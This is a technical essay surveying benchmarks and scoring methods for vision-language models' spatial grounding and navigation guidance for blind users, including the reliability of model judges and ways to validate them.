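*GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could draw boxes around objects in large, crowded photos, given 1,005 descriptions of those objects. The median object covers 1% of its image, and a description might identify a flag by the five flags to its right. Models had scored above 90% on older tests with short descriptions. The best of the 25 models tested on *GroundingME*, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, scored 45.1% when a box needed an IoU above 0.5 to count as correct. Its score fell to 38.5% at a threshold of 0.75 and to 29.1% at 0.9.

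About a fifth of the descriptions in *GroundingME* match nothing in the photo, for example because they give a child the wrong clothes. The prompt told models to return an empty result for these, but most models, including the best one, never did, which lowers their total scores. On the descriptions that do match an object, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B's score works out at about 56%. People asked whether a description matched anything were right 91% of the time. When a model is used for guidance, drawing a box around the wrong child resembles giving directions to a toaster that isn't there, so testers should report these errors separately from badly placed boxes.

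*Point-It-Out* (2025) comes closer to what a robot needs. Some of its roughly 500 questions name the object or part to find, such as a drawer handle. Others only describe a task, such as flushing a toilet, and the model has to work out where to press. In about 100 other tasks, the model draws a path for a robot arm.

Models trained specifically to locate things, such as Molmo-7B and Qwen2.5-VL, did better on the first two kinds than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But even they scored below 0.5 on object parts, and no model reached 0.4 on finding where to act on an object. Molmo and Qwen also drew poor paths, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's paths scored almost 4 out of 5. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date, but they show that a good pointing score doesn't guarantee a usable movement.

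*Point-It-Out* also adjusts IoU for objects that don't fill a rectangle. It divides the IoU between the model's box and the object's outline by the IoU between the tightest possible box and the same outline, so the tightest box always scores 1.

However, a worse box can score more than 1. For example, a saucepan's body might fill a square of 200 by 200 pixels, with a handle 100 pixels long and 20 pixels thick. The outline covers 42,000 pixels and the tightest box 60,000, so their IoU is 0.70. A box around the body alone has an IoU of 40,000 / 42,000 = 0.95 with the outline, so its adjusted score is 0.95 / 0.70 = 1.36. This box scores higher than the tightest one even though it cuts off the handle, which is the part the robot needs. A separate outline for the handle avoids the problem.

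### Placing an object from someone else's description

A household robot may hear about an object from a person who was standing somewhere else when they saw it. In *Contextual Observer Grounding*, Shirasaka, Zhang and Bisk (2026) tested models on this problem in 47 simulated houses. A model received up to 30 pictures of a house and a sentence such as "While replacing the bulb, I spotted the book to the left of the bed." The object usually didn't appear in the pictures. The model had to work out where the speaker had been, choose a picture and give the pixel where the object would be.

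The researchers wrote three versions of each request, with 813 examples per version. In the first, the model had to infer the speaker's position from the activity. In the second, the sentence also named the object the speaker was using, such as the floor lamp. In the third, the model got a picture from the speaker's viewpoint and needed only to place the book.

They measured the distance between the model's point and the correct one after dividing the horizontal distance by the image's width and the vertical distance by its height. A horizontal error of 0.1 is a tenth of the image's width.

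| Model | Position inferred | Position stated | Speaker's view given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| MolmoPoint-8B | 0.294 | 0.282 | 0.237 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.463 | 0.464 | 0.367 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.449 | 0.440 | 0.488 |

Telling a model which object the speaker was using changed its error by at most 0.012, so working out the activity was not the main difficulty. Seeing the speaker's view helped most models more, but GPT-5.4's average error of 0.189 is still about 97 pixels in an image 512 pixels wide.

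A simple baseline would make the scores easier to interpret. If the correct points were spread evenly over the image, always choosing the centre would give an average error of about 0.38. Four of the eight models did worse than that when they had to infer the speaker's position. This comparison is rough because the real points are probably not spread evenly. A tester could calculate the exact baseline from the answer key.

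Scoring against a single correct point is also too strict for some relations. A book can be anywhere on a bed and still be "on the bed", but Shirasaka and colleagues measured error as the distance from one reference point. They note that this partly explains the larger errors for objects on top of others. For such relations, a tester could accept any point within the allowed area.

The averages also leave out unusable answers. Gemma 4 gave a readable answer to only about 40% of requests in the first two versions, so its average errors there cover fewer than half of the cases. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason through the speaker's viewpoint lowered its error from 0.372 to 0.294 when it had to infer the position, but its response rate also fell, from 100% to 85%.

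In a small test with pictures of two real houses, people judged whether each point was acceptable, and unusable answers counted as failures. Gemma 4 succeeded in 47% of cases with the speaker's view and GPT-5.4 in 41%, which reverses their order in the simulation. Each version had 34 cases, so they differ by only about two cases.

### Errors in the output format

A model may locate an object correctly but write its coordinates in a form that the scoring program misreads. Suppose the kettle is 3,000 pixels across and 1,200 pixels down in a photo that is 3,000 pixels high. If the model writes the vertical coordinate first, the program places the kettle 1,200 pixels across, on the bottom edge of the photo. That position is 16 degrees left of centre, which rounds to eleven o'clock, the same wrong answer a mirrored frame gives.

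This problem affects current tests. *GroundingME* asked most models for the horizontal coordinate first but had to ask Gemini 2.5 for the vertical coordinate first, which improved that model's accuracy. It left out GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 because their boxes were badly displaced and none of the formats it tried gave usable results.

In one of their examples, GPT-5's box for a green stool doesn't touch the correct one. Yet multiplying all four coordinates by 1.8 gives an IoU of about 0.58, which would pass. GPT-5 may have been given a smaller version of the image and returned coordinates for that version. One example can't establish this, especially when the factor comes from the correct answer. No single factor comes close to fixing Claude's box for the same stool.

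Scale errors can also be hard to notice. Shirasaka and colleagues asked for pixel coordinates from 0 to 511, but Qwen3-VL-32B often used a scale from 0 to 1,000. When it had to infer the speaker's position, 21.0% of its horizontal coordinates fell outside the image. Others may have been wrong but still within range. For example, a point 40% of the way across is 400 on the model's scale, but the scoring program would place it 78% of the way across a 512-pixel image. The published error for this model therefore includes mistakes about both position and scale.

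The type of output can matter even more than the coordinates. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) compared written answers with image answers. On depth questions, SenseNova-Vision-7B-MoT scored 33.3% when it answered in words and 83.3% when it answered in images. On size questions, it scored 74.3% in words and 11.4% in images. Neither form alone reliably measures what this model can do.

To separate format errors from perception errors, a tester can start with images of one bright dot on a plain background. The dots should be at known places away from the diagonal, because swapping equal coordinates changes nothing. The format is the cause if the same swap or rescaling corrects the model's answers for every dot, but not if the answers are scattered around the right places. The tester can also ask in words which side the object is on. If the answer is "right" but the model's point is on the left, the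 problem is probably with coordinates.

The tester should then fix one conversion for each model and apply it to every answer in the main test. Choosing the best conversion separately for each answer would give the model several chances to be right. For a robot, the uncorrected score matters too, because the arm will reach for the wrong place whatever caused the error. Spoken guidance doesn't need pixel coordinates, so a model that writes them in the wrong order shouldn't lose marks for guidance.

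### Where models match people

The best current model matches the human score at working out how the rooms of a home connect. A model from earlier in 2026 already did as well as people on some navigation tasks. Models have remained well behind people at describing spatial relations from another viewpoint and predicting how a scene will look after something moves.

*Show, Don't Tell* allows a comparison across abilities with a single model, GPT-5.4, answering in words.

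| Ability | People | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Trajectories | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Depth | 100% | 76.7% |
| Orientation | 92.5% | 67.5% |
| Relations between objects | 88.6% | 42.9% |
| Taking another perspective | 91.4% | 31.4% |

All the navigation scores are multiples of one thirtieth, so there were probably only about 30 questions. The standard error of GPT-5.4's score would be about 7 points, so the tie could hide a real difference. The gaps of 46 and 60 points in the last two rows are much too large to be explained by sampling error.

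*SpaceCast-Bench*, from October 2026, tests newer models on harder questions about relations. A model sees several views of a room. Some questions are about the room as it is, and others ask what would be true if someone moved an object or turned the whole layout around. People scored 87.2%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of 21 models, scored 58.0%. Random guessing would score 25.9%. After the correction for chance, people score 0.83 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.43.

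Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged about 67% on questions about rooms as they were, but 45.3% when the question involved moving or removing one object. The first figure is more relevant to advice about a single photo. Six models specially trained on spatial tasks scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, close to random guessing, so their good results on the tests they trained for had not carried over.

The viewpoint mattered here too. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 39.3% on directions from the camera's viewpoint but only 16.2% from an object's viewpoint, which is below chance and suggests that the model often made the same kind of mistake instead of guessing. When Li, Su and colleagues added written 3D data about the room, the proprietary models they retested gained an average of 30.7 points, so much of the difficulty lay in working out the layout from the pictures.

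None of the 21 models is from the Gemini 4 or GPT-6 series, which score much higher than their predecessors on Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*. In this test, an AI agent gets about 20 photos of an apartment and has to draw its floor plan. Each agent works through 50 apartments and can keep notes between them. A score of 0 is equivalent to random guessing, and 1 is perfect. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 0.586, the same as the human score, though people did only 12 of the apartments. GPT-6 Astra scores 0.497, compared with 0.271 for GPT-5.4.

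Half of the score comes from the connections between rooms. Andon Labs divides the number of connections that appear in both the agent's plan and the real one by the number that appear in either, as in IoU. The number of doors per room and the total number of rooms also count. The scoring program ignores rotation and reflection, so a plan that swaps left and right throughout the apartment loses no points, even though someone using it for guidance would be told that a kettle at one o'clock is at eleven o'clock.

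The GPT-6 series still has difficulty with object positions when the view changes. In *Same Space or Not*, GPT-6 Astra Pro did far worse than people at spotting objects that had moved.

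## Choosing human, model or programmed judges

A trained person, a program or a model judge can score objects and positions by reading each answer and comparing its claims with the answer key. A model judge is a language model or VLM used to score another model's answers.

| Judge | Cost | Typical errors | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | Minutes per answer | Overlooked omissions, different readings of vague directions | Anything outside the photo, unless they have the key |
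| Model judge with only the photo | Seconds per answer | Misread positions, a preference for detailed answers | Its own misreadings |
| Model judge with the answer key | Seconds per answer, plus making the key | Misread wording | Anything missing from the key |
| Program with the answer key | Writing the program and the key, then almost nothing | Failure on unexpected wording | Anything missing from the key or its rules |

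If two people each spend two minutes checking every one of 1,200 answers, the work takes 80 hours in total. A model judge in *VIABLE* took about 13.5 seconds per answer, so checking the same number would take about 4.5 hours.

Human judges do better with a fixed procedure. *PoSh* (2025), which evaluates detailed image descriptions, gives annotators the image, a correct description and the generated one. They first mark errors in the generated description, then mark details in the correct description that the generated one leaves out, selecting as little text as possible each time. The second step makes them look for omissions.

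### When the judge makes the same mistake

A judge that sees only the photo has to locate the objects itself, which is the task the model under test may have failed. Suppose the model puts a kettle on the wrong side in 20 of 100 photos, so its true accuracy is 80%, and the judge also misreads 20 photos. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge approves 4 of the 20 wrong answers and rejects 16 of the 80 right ones, so it reports an accuracy of 68%. If the judge makes the same mistakes on the same 20 photos, it approves every answer and reports 100%.

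A VLM judge may share the tested model's mistakes because VLMs often misread scenes in regular ways. In the main models that Cui and colleagues tested, 64–93% of errors about left and right or up and down stayed the same when the question asked about the other object. A judge with the same tendency would approve many of these wrong answers. A judge from another developer may share fewer of the model's mistakes, but the tester can't assume it shares none.

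### How often VLM judges go wrong

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted 1,253 errors of 18 kinds in answers about images. Ninety of them swapped a spatial relation, such as saying a book was on top of a table instead of under it. When four leading models scored one answer at a time with a simple prompt, 32–44% of the errors left the score unchanged. Errors about visible things, including the spatial swaps, were among the hardest to detect this way.

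The researchers also made 473 edits, such as paraphrases, that should not affect the score. The table shows how often each type of edit affected Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdict.

| Judging method | Planted errors | Harmless edits |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 67.7% | 56.6% |
| Original and edited answers side by side, compared on several aspects | 88.4% | 87.3% |
| One answer, with the original as a reference | 84.9% | 82.7% |

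Khan and colleagues recommend side-by-side comparison because it missed the fewest errors. But the harmless edits affected Gemini's verdict almost as often as the errors did, and a judge that preferred the unedited text would produce the same pattern. A low miss rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge has found the errors.

*VIABLE* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to add one of twelve listed failures to correct answers for blind users, then gave judges two guesses to identify it. GPT-5.4 succeeded 52.6% of the time and the best open model 24.6%, compared with 16.7% for two random guesses. Omitted evidence was among the hardest failures to identify, even for the best judges. These figures understate how often judges noticed a problem, because a judge could notice an error but mislabel it.

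GPT-5.4 also chose its own answer over the reference answer in 94.2% of pairs, whichever answer came first. Some of its answers may have been better, but it should not be the only judge of its own guidance.

Judges can also favour detail over truth. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' choices between two answers with people's choices. GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. Removing the image lowered its overall agreement only from 66.5% to 65.5%. Such a judge might prefer the kitchen answer with the invented toaster because the toaster makes it more specific.

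The preference for detail shrank but remained when the two answers were about equally long. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that some judges strongly favoured a longer version of an answer even when the meaning was the same. But in *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of text-only judging, three models preferred padded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was almost neutral.

### Giving the judge the answer key

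The remedy for shared misreadings is to give the judge the answer key, so that it no longer has to find the kettle. It then needs only to compare two pieces of text. Instead of asking "How good is this guidance from 1 to 5?", the tester can ask:

- Does the answer place the kettle at one o'clock?
- Does it mention the stool before telling the user to move forward?
- Does it warn that the hob is on?
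- Does it mention any object that is not on this list?

Narrow yes/no questions also avoid a problem with overall scores, because they leave judges no middle score to choose. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) found that judges often gave scores near 3 to answers that deserved a 1, and scored the best answers too low.

The judge should receive the claims without any argument for them. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), adding an ordinary explanation to the same image and answer shifted verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion.

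*InteractScience* (2025) gave judges reference pictures and checklists for scoring interactive science demonstrations. People who inspected 200 decisions found fewer than 5% wrong, and three different judges ranked the tested models in the same order. The task differs from guidance, but the result supports having judges check specific points against a reference.

Gaps in the answer key also mislead model judges. In *Trust but Verify*, Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues describe a judge whose notes on a photo mentioned only "four puppies". It gave the answer "four labradoodle puppies" one point out of five because its notes omitted the breed, although the breed was correct.

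Having the judge write its own reference answer doesn't solve the problem. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the question before judging, its agreement with people rose from 26.3% to 31.8% on cases where detail was misleading, but its overall agreement fell slightly because it rejected true details missing from its own answer. The judge's answer can also contain the same misreading that the answer key is meant to prevent.

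### PROVE

PROVE, the benchmark that Prabhu and colleagues introduced, replaces most of the judge's work with a program. It has five steps:

1. **Start from a detailed caption.** People wrote the captions, which average 136 words, for about 5,000 photos.
2. **Turn the caption into a scene graph.** This is a list of objects, their properties and the relations between them, such as "kettle", "kettle is steel" and "kettle on counter". A language model extracted about 41 such facts per photo.
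3. **Write questions with checking programs.** GPT-4o wrote 10 to 15 questions and answers per photo, each with a short program that looks up the answer in the graph.
4. **Run the programs.** The researchers discarded a question if its program failed or returned a different answer. Further filters removed about half of the rest, which left 10,600 questions.
5. **Score the responses.** A language model splits each response into facts, and software compares them with the graph.

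The checking programs test the questions, not the responses. For the responses, PROVE calculates a form of recall and a form of precision:

helpfulness = facts from the correct answer found in the response / facts in the correct answer

truthfulness = response facts supported by the caption or the image / all response facts

The helpfulness score leaves out facts already in the question. Suppose the question is "Where is the kettle?" and the correct answer is "on the counter, at your one o'clock". That answer adds three facts: there is a counter, the kettle is on it, and the kettle is at one o'clock. The response "on the counter beside the toaster" contains two of the three, so its helpfulness is 67%. The response makes five claims: there is a kettle, there is a counter, there is a toaster, the kettle is on the counter, and the kettle is beside the toaster. Two are false because there is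 no toaster, so its truthfulness is 60%.

The twelve models in the study are from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the scores still show why the two measures should be kept separate.

| Model | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 85.7% |
| InternVL2-26B | 54.6% | 82.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.5% | 87.3% |

GPT-4o was the most helpful and LLaVA-1.5-7B the most truthful. Across all the models, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.1.

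People checked 170 of the questions and answers and judged 98.2% of the answers correct. They also rated responses from four models. PROVE's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.81 for helpfulness and 0.57 for truthfulness, while scores from GPT-4o-mini as a judge correlated at 0.58 and 0.30. The lower figure for truthfulness comes partly from the image check, in which another model decides whether the photo supports a fact that the caption lacks. PROVE overestimated truthfulness by 11% on average with this check, but removing it made PROVE underestimate truthfulness by 15% and lowered the correlation to 0.39.

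The way PROVE compares facts is also a weakness for spatial guidance. It counts two facts as matching if their wording is similar enough, with a cut-off of 0.75. In one published example, GPT-4o answered that a wall with five stripes had four, yet the helpfulness score was 78.4%. "Left of the hob" and "right of the hob" also differ by only one word. For directions and numbers, a tester should require an exact match or calculate the error.

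### PerceptionRubrics

*PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge that is not given the image. The judge receives the tested model's description of the image and a list of checkpoints, and marks each checkpoint true or false. The benchmark has 10,718 checkpoints for 1,038 crowded images, including street scenes, documents and app screens.

The checkpoints come from long reference captions. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed 1.8 each described an image, then compared and rewrote the descriptions for up to two rounds. The researchers discarded the image if the models could not agree on the best caption. Otherwise, people checked the caption against the image.

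Gemini 3 Pro then wrote two sets of checkpoints. "Must-Right" checkpoints cover prominent facts that any good description should include, in general terms, so "dog" is enough for a golden retriever. To write the "Easy-Wrong" checkpoints, Gemini compared the reference caption with descriptions from several models and turned their common mistakes into rules, such as "The response must NOT mention the presence of a dog". For the kitchen, a Must-Right checkpoint could require the stool, and an Easy-Wrong checkpoint could forbid a toaster if several models had wrongly mentioned one.

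The Must-Right checkpoints form a gate, so a description that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of Easy-Wrong checkpoints it passes. GPT-4o passed 70.0% of the individual Must-Right checkpoints, but it passed all of them for only 32.3% of images, and its final score was 12.6%. Seed-2.0-Lite scored highest of the 25 models at 70.1%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash at 69.9%.

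A gate also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of correct checkpoints and these errors are independent, a perfect description with four Must-Right checkpoints has a 19% chance of scoring zero (1 − 0.95⁴). The judge therefore has to be very accurate on the checkpoints that control the gate.

To test agreement with people, Wei and colleagues compared their scores with Vision Arena, where users vote on models' responses to images. Both ranked the models in the same order, and their scores had a correlation of 0.916. But the comparison covered only five models, so a 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.18 to 0.99. Votes on general quality also can't show whether the judge marked individual checkpoints correctly.

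Replacing the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, with GPT-5.5 raised scores by about six points but kept the order of the three models tested. This is good evidence that the choice of judge matters little for ranking those models. It is weaker evidence that the captions are accurate, because both judges relied on them. If all three captioning models misread a scene in the same way, only the human check could catch the error. Discarding images on which the captioning models disagreed may also have removed some of the hardest scenes.

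### SceneCritic

When the tester has the objects' exact positions, a program can calculate spatial relations without using an image. *SceneCritic* (Sengupta, Ao and Cascante-Bonilla, 2026) does this for AI-generated room layouts, which researchers usually evaluate by showing rendered views to a VLM.

The VLM's scores depended on the view. In one example, the same, unchanged piano room scored 75% from one viewpoint and 55% from another. For one layout method, Gemini 2.5 Pro's orientation score differed by about 19 points between the top view and the left view. Even when it scored the same top view twice, one of its scores changed by almost nine points. Changing the viewpoint could also reverse the ranking of layout methods.

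SceneCritic reads each object's position, size and orientation from the layout. It checks whether the objects make sense together, whether they face a suitable way and whether they overlap. The rules for the first two checks come from statistics on existing rooms and images, such as how large a desk usually is and whether it stands against a wall. It identifies each violation, so a person can check it.

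Sixteen people compared pairs of layouts. SceneCritic's judgments matched theirs in 94% of comparisons for simple rooms and 83% for complex ones, while the VLM's matched in 59% and 47%. These percentages fit fractions such as 17 of 18 and 8 of 17, so they probably come from few comparisons. The difference is still large, and SceneCritic's judgments always matched people's on overlap, which depends only on geometry.

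Its rules about typical rooms would not suit an answer key. A kettle on the floor is unusual, but if the key lists it there, an answer that says so is correct. The geometric part can be reused well. A model judge can extract "one o'clock" from the guidance, and a program can compare it with the direction calculated from the tape measurements.

### Validating a judge

At least two people should label a sample of claims without seeing the judge's verdicts, then settle their disagreements. The tester should then compare the agreed labels with the judge's verdicts. Suppose that, in a sample of 100 claims, people mark 90 correct and 10 wrong.

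| | People: correct | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 86 | 4 |
| Judge: wrong | 4 | 6 |

The judge agrees with people on 92 of 100 claims, but a judge that approved everything would agree on 90, so 92% is less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa corrects for this the same way that the correction for guessing on relations does, but it uses agreement instead of accuracy.

Both the people and the judge mark 90% of claims correct, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56. Kappa is zero for the judge that approves everything.

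Agreement between people also needs to be corrected for chance. Sengupta and colleagues report that their annotators agreed 81.6% of the time on simple rooms, but a version of kappa for larger groups was only 0.30 to 0.46. When people agree this little, a judge that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong.

The tester should report missed errors and false rejections separately, because kappa combines them into one number. This judge misses 4 of the 10 wrong claims and rejects 4 of the 90 correct ones. With only ten wrong claims, its true miss rate could be from about 17% to 69%.

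Planting errors gives a larger sample of wrong claims. The tester takes answers that people have confirmed as correct and changes one thing in each, such as adding a toaster, removing a stool or swapping left and right. If a judge misses ten of 100 left-right swaps, the 95% margin on its miss rate is about 6 points either way.

A tester who swaps left and right in an answer should reverse every direction in it. If the tester changes only "one o'clock" to "eleven o'clock", the answer still sends the user to the right, and a judge can notice the contradiction without the photo or the key. The fully swapped answer should fail against the original key and pass against a mirrored one.

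The test also needs edits that keep the meaning, such as replacing "in the way" with "blocking your path". *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) applies the same principle to simulated scenes, checking whether a verdict changes when the facts change and stays the same when only the presentation does. A judge that rejects 90% of swapped answers but also 85% of paraphrased ones is mostly reacting to the fact that the answers were edited.

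People should check the planted errors too. In *VIABLE*, two of the researchers reviewed 200 altered answers and found the intended failure in 94.8% of them and an unintended one in 6.8%. *VIABLE* also warns that natural errors may be subtler than planted ones, so planted errors can't replace the human-labelled sample.

A judge that passes these checks may still fail under other conditions. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) discusses the alt-test, which checks whether a judge matches a panel of people at least as well as a person left out of the panel does. The result applies to only one input and one configuration, and the study found that even irrelevant images made judges less stable. The tester should therefore repeat the validation after changing the judge's model, its instructions or the material it receives.

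## Keeping grounding apart from overall answer quality

Once a judge has marked the claims in an answer, the tester has to decide how to report the marks. Guidance also has to be clear, complete and short enough to follow. Combining these qualities with grounding in one score works only if grounding and overall quality usually go together. This section tests the claim that an answer can be clear, complete and well liked but wrong about the scene, or accurate about the scene but useless.

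The kitchen case includes an example of each. The answer that puts the kettle at eleven o'clock is short, gives its steps in order and warns about the hob, but it sends the user towards the hob. The answer "You are standing in a kitchen" contains no errors, but it doesn't help the user. The important questions for scoring are whether real models differ in this way and whether ratings and automatic scores reflect the difference.

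### What people rate when they rate guidance

Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Task-Aware Predictor for Image-Text Alignment*, built VL-GuideData, a dataset of rated guidance for blind and low-vision pedestrians (called Eye4All in an earlier version of the paper). Three small open models wrote answers about street photos, and GPT-4o mini rewrote them. Eight blind and low-vision people took part in pilot studies, but the main ratings came from 25 sighted annotators asked to judge the answers from a blind user's point of view. Two or three annotators scored each of the 2,112 samples on seven scales.

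| Scale | What the annotators judged | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Direction accuracy | Clock directions, left and right | 1 to 5 |
| Depth accuracy | Distances in metres or steps | 1 to 5 |
| Safety | Whether a blind person can carry out the steps safely | 1 to 5 |
| Sufficiency | Whether the answer has all the necessary information | 1 to 5 |
| Conciseness | Whether it avoids unnecessary words | 1 to 5 |
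| Hallucination | Whether it is free of invented or irrelevant details, repetition and illogical order | Yes or no |
| Overall | How useful the answer is | 1 to 5 |

On the direction and depth scales, 5 means everything is accurate. One error gives a 4, two errors a 3 and three errors a 2, while 1 means nothing is accurate. These scales are quick to use but have gaps. If an answer gives only one direction and gets it wrong, both 4 and 1 fit. An answer with five wrong directions and five right ones fits none of the scores. A clock direction that is one hour off lowers the score as much as swapping left and right.

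An answer that repeats a sentence fails the hallucination scale even if every object it mentions is real. Annotators failed nearly 1,000 responses on this scale, but a tester can't tell from that figure how many contained invented objects.

Two published samples show how an answer can look helpful but get positions wrong. In one, the directions to a café include "turn left in the 1 o'clock direction", although one o'clock is to the right. On a scale from 0 to 1, annotators gave the answer 0.83 for safety, 0.75 for sufficiency and 0.67 overall. Its scores for direction and depth were 0.42 and 0.58, but the two versions of the paper differ on which score is which. In the other sample, the model put a red post box at three o'clock, 15 metres away, and the annotator corrected this to ten o'clock and five metres. Although the direction was off by 150 degrees, the model's answer had a scene description,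 a list of obstacles and numbered steps, as the corrected one did.

To find what usually drives an overall rating, which individual samples can't show, Kim, An and colleagues calculated how closely each scale correlated with the overall score, but the paper reports two sets of results. In the text, sufficiency has the highest correlation (0.85) and hallucination the lowest (0.35), which would put direction and depth somewhere between. A figure caption in the later version gives 0.33 for sufficiency and 0.31 for "nonactionability", which is not one of the seven scales and appears to come from the pilot studies.

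Sufficiency comes first either way, but the rating form may have exaggerated its importance. In the published screenshot, the question for the overall score is whether the response provides all the necessary information to complete the task. The question for sufficiency is almost identical, so annotators would naturally give similar scores for both. The low correlation for hallucination may also be partly an artefact, because yes/no ratings usually correlate less well with five-point ones. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how much people value grounding, but they do show that a tester can't assume an overall score measures it.

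Sighted annotators may also want different guidance than the people who need it. In *Generating Contextually-Relevant Navigation Instructions for Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), blind and low-vision participants rated the instructions less useful than sighted participants did. The blind and low-vision participants wanted more specific instructions in confined spaces such as kitchens than in open ones, and one found the machine-written instructions wordy or condescending. The group was small, so the comments are more informative than the scores.

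Blind people's ratings also reflect things other than accuracy. In *Audo-Sight* (2026), eight legally blind people compared a new assistant with GPT-5 without knowing which was which, and they named response speed as a large reason for their ratings. Speed and tone matter to users, but they don't show whether an assistant has given an object's correct position. A blind rater who has no description of the scene can't mark down a false direction that sounds plausible. Blind people should therefore judge whether guidance is useful, and the tester should check its accuracy against the answer key.

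### Automatic quality scores

Many researchers score captions automatically with CLIP, a model that gives matching images and texts similar vectors. CLIP-Score is the similarity between the image's vector and the caption's. Kim, An and colleagues tested this score and several related ones on ordinary captions and on guidance that blind and low-vision people had rated.

The table shows Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. Ignoring ties, it is the share of pairs of items that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

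| Score | Captions rated by experts | Guidance rated by blind and low-vision people |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Score | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| LongCLIP-Score | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| PAC-Score | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| BLIP-Score | 0.57 | 0.10 |

CLIP and LongCLIP scores probably reflect mainly whether the text and the picture are about the same things, and changing "one o'clock" to "eleven o'clock" leaves the topic the same. CLIP also reads at most 77 tokens, so it misses the end of most guidance, but this can't fully explain its poor results because LongCLIP reads 248 tokens and does hardly any better.

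The scores also did badly at a simpler task. Annotators had corrected the models' answers, and the test was whether each score rated the correction above the original. CLIP-Score did so in 34.6% of pairs and LongCLIP-Score in 17.9%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The annotators' instructions included deleting irrelevant sentences, and a score that favours text with more objects in it may have penalised the shorter versions.

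VL-Guide-S is the researchers' own evaluator, which the earlier version of the paper calls Multi-TAP. They built it in two stages:

1. **One overall score.** They added a layer to a VLM that turns its internal representation of the image and text into a single number, then trained the model to match people's ratings of captions and generated images.
2. **Seven separate scores.** They froze the model and fitted a simple linear formula from the same representation to each of the seven scales. The ratings for this stage came from GPT-4o mini.

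Kim, An and colleagues did not calculate the overall score from the other scores, because a weighted sum of fixed scales may not capture overall quality. Separate scores also show where the evaluator fails. When the researchers divided each scale into high and low ratings, four versions of Multi-TAP matched the human labels 73–74% of the time for safety, but only 42–46% for direction and 41–48% for depth, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

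The training ratings may be part of the problem, because if GPT-4o mini misjudged directions, the evaluator learned to reproduce its mistakes. The later version of the paper also describes a smaller evaluator, which started from BLIP-Score and was trained partly on guidance. Its correlation with blind participants' ratings was 0.103, compared with 0.101 for BLIP-Score. Neither evaluator can replace an answer key for checking grounding.

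### Helping a simulated person

Rating a single answer can't show what happens when someone acts on it. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced IVG-Bench, in which models guide a simulated person through a whole task. It has 315 scenarios: 150 cooking tasks in a kitchen, 75 chores such as tidying up in an apartment, and 90 tasks that involve changing settings on a phone.

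A VLM plays the person, following a profile that sets their skill, trust in AI, speed and tolerance for interruptions. The model under test watches and can only talk. At certain points the software makes the person make a mistake, such as adding the wrong ingredient or serving raw food. The model should notice and persuade them to stop. The scenario then continues from whatever the person does next, so bad advice can affect later events.

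Two model judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.7 Flash, mark each response. They receive the true state of the scene from the simulator and mark five dimensions, leaving out any that don't apply:

| Dimension | What a response has to do |
|---|---|
| Factual grounding | Make only true claims about the current state and the person's past actions, and mention only objects, places, controls and rules that exist |
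| Situational relevance | Address what the person is doing or asking |
| Actionable guidance | Give a first step the person can take now, and advice that advances the task or repairs an error |
| User intent uptake | Answer objections with something new and respect the person's stated wishes |
| Conciseness | Say only what the person needs now |

Factual grounding here covers more than whether a model describes a scene correctly. "You have already chopped the tomato" fails if the tomato is whole, even if the model locates it correctly, and the phone tasks have no physical room to describe. A low score therefore doesn't measure how often a model misplaces objects. In the apartment, models also receive maps and information about nearby objects, so a true statement may not be based on the images.

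The table shows results for five of the 17 models in the kitchen. Task success means finishing the dish correctly within the time limit.

| Model | Task success | Factual grounding | Situational relevance | Actionable guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.1% | 69.3% | 92.4% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.4% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 65.5% |
| Muse Glimmer | 40.7% | 28.9% | 68.6% | 33.7% |
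| GPT-6 Astra | 40.2% | 80.5% | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| StreamingVLM | 5.3% | 73.9% | 6.6% | 16.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest success rate across all three settings, at 53.5%, but Gemini 4 Argon's average works out to nearly the same, 53.4%. Both did well with phones and badly in the apartment, where no model finished more than 15.6% of tasks in time.

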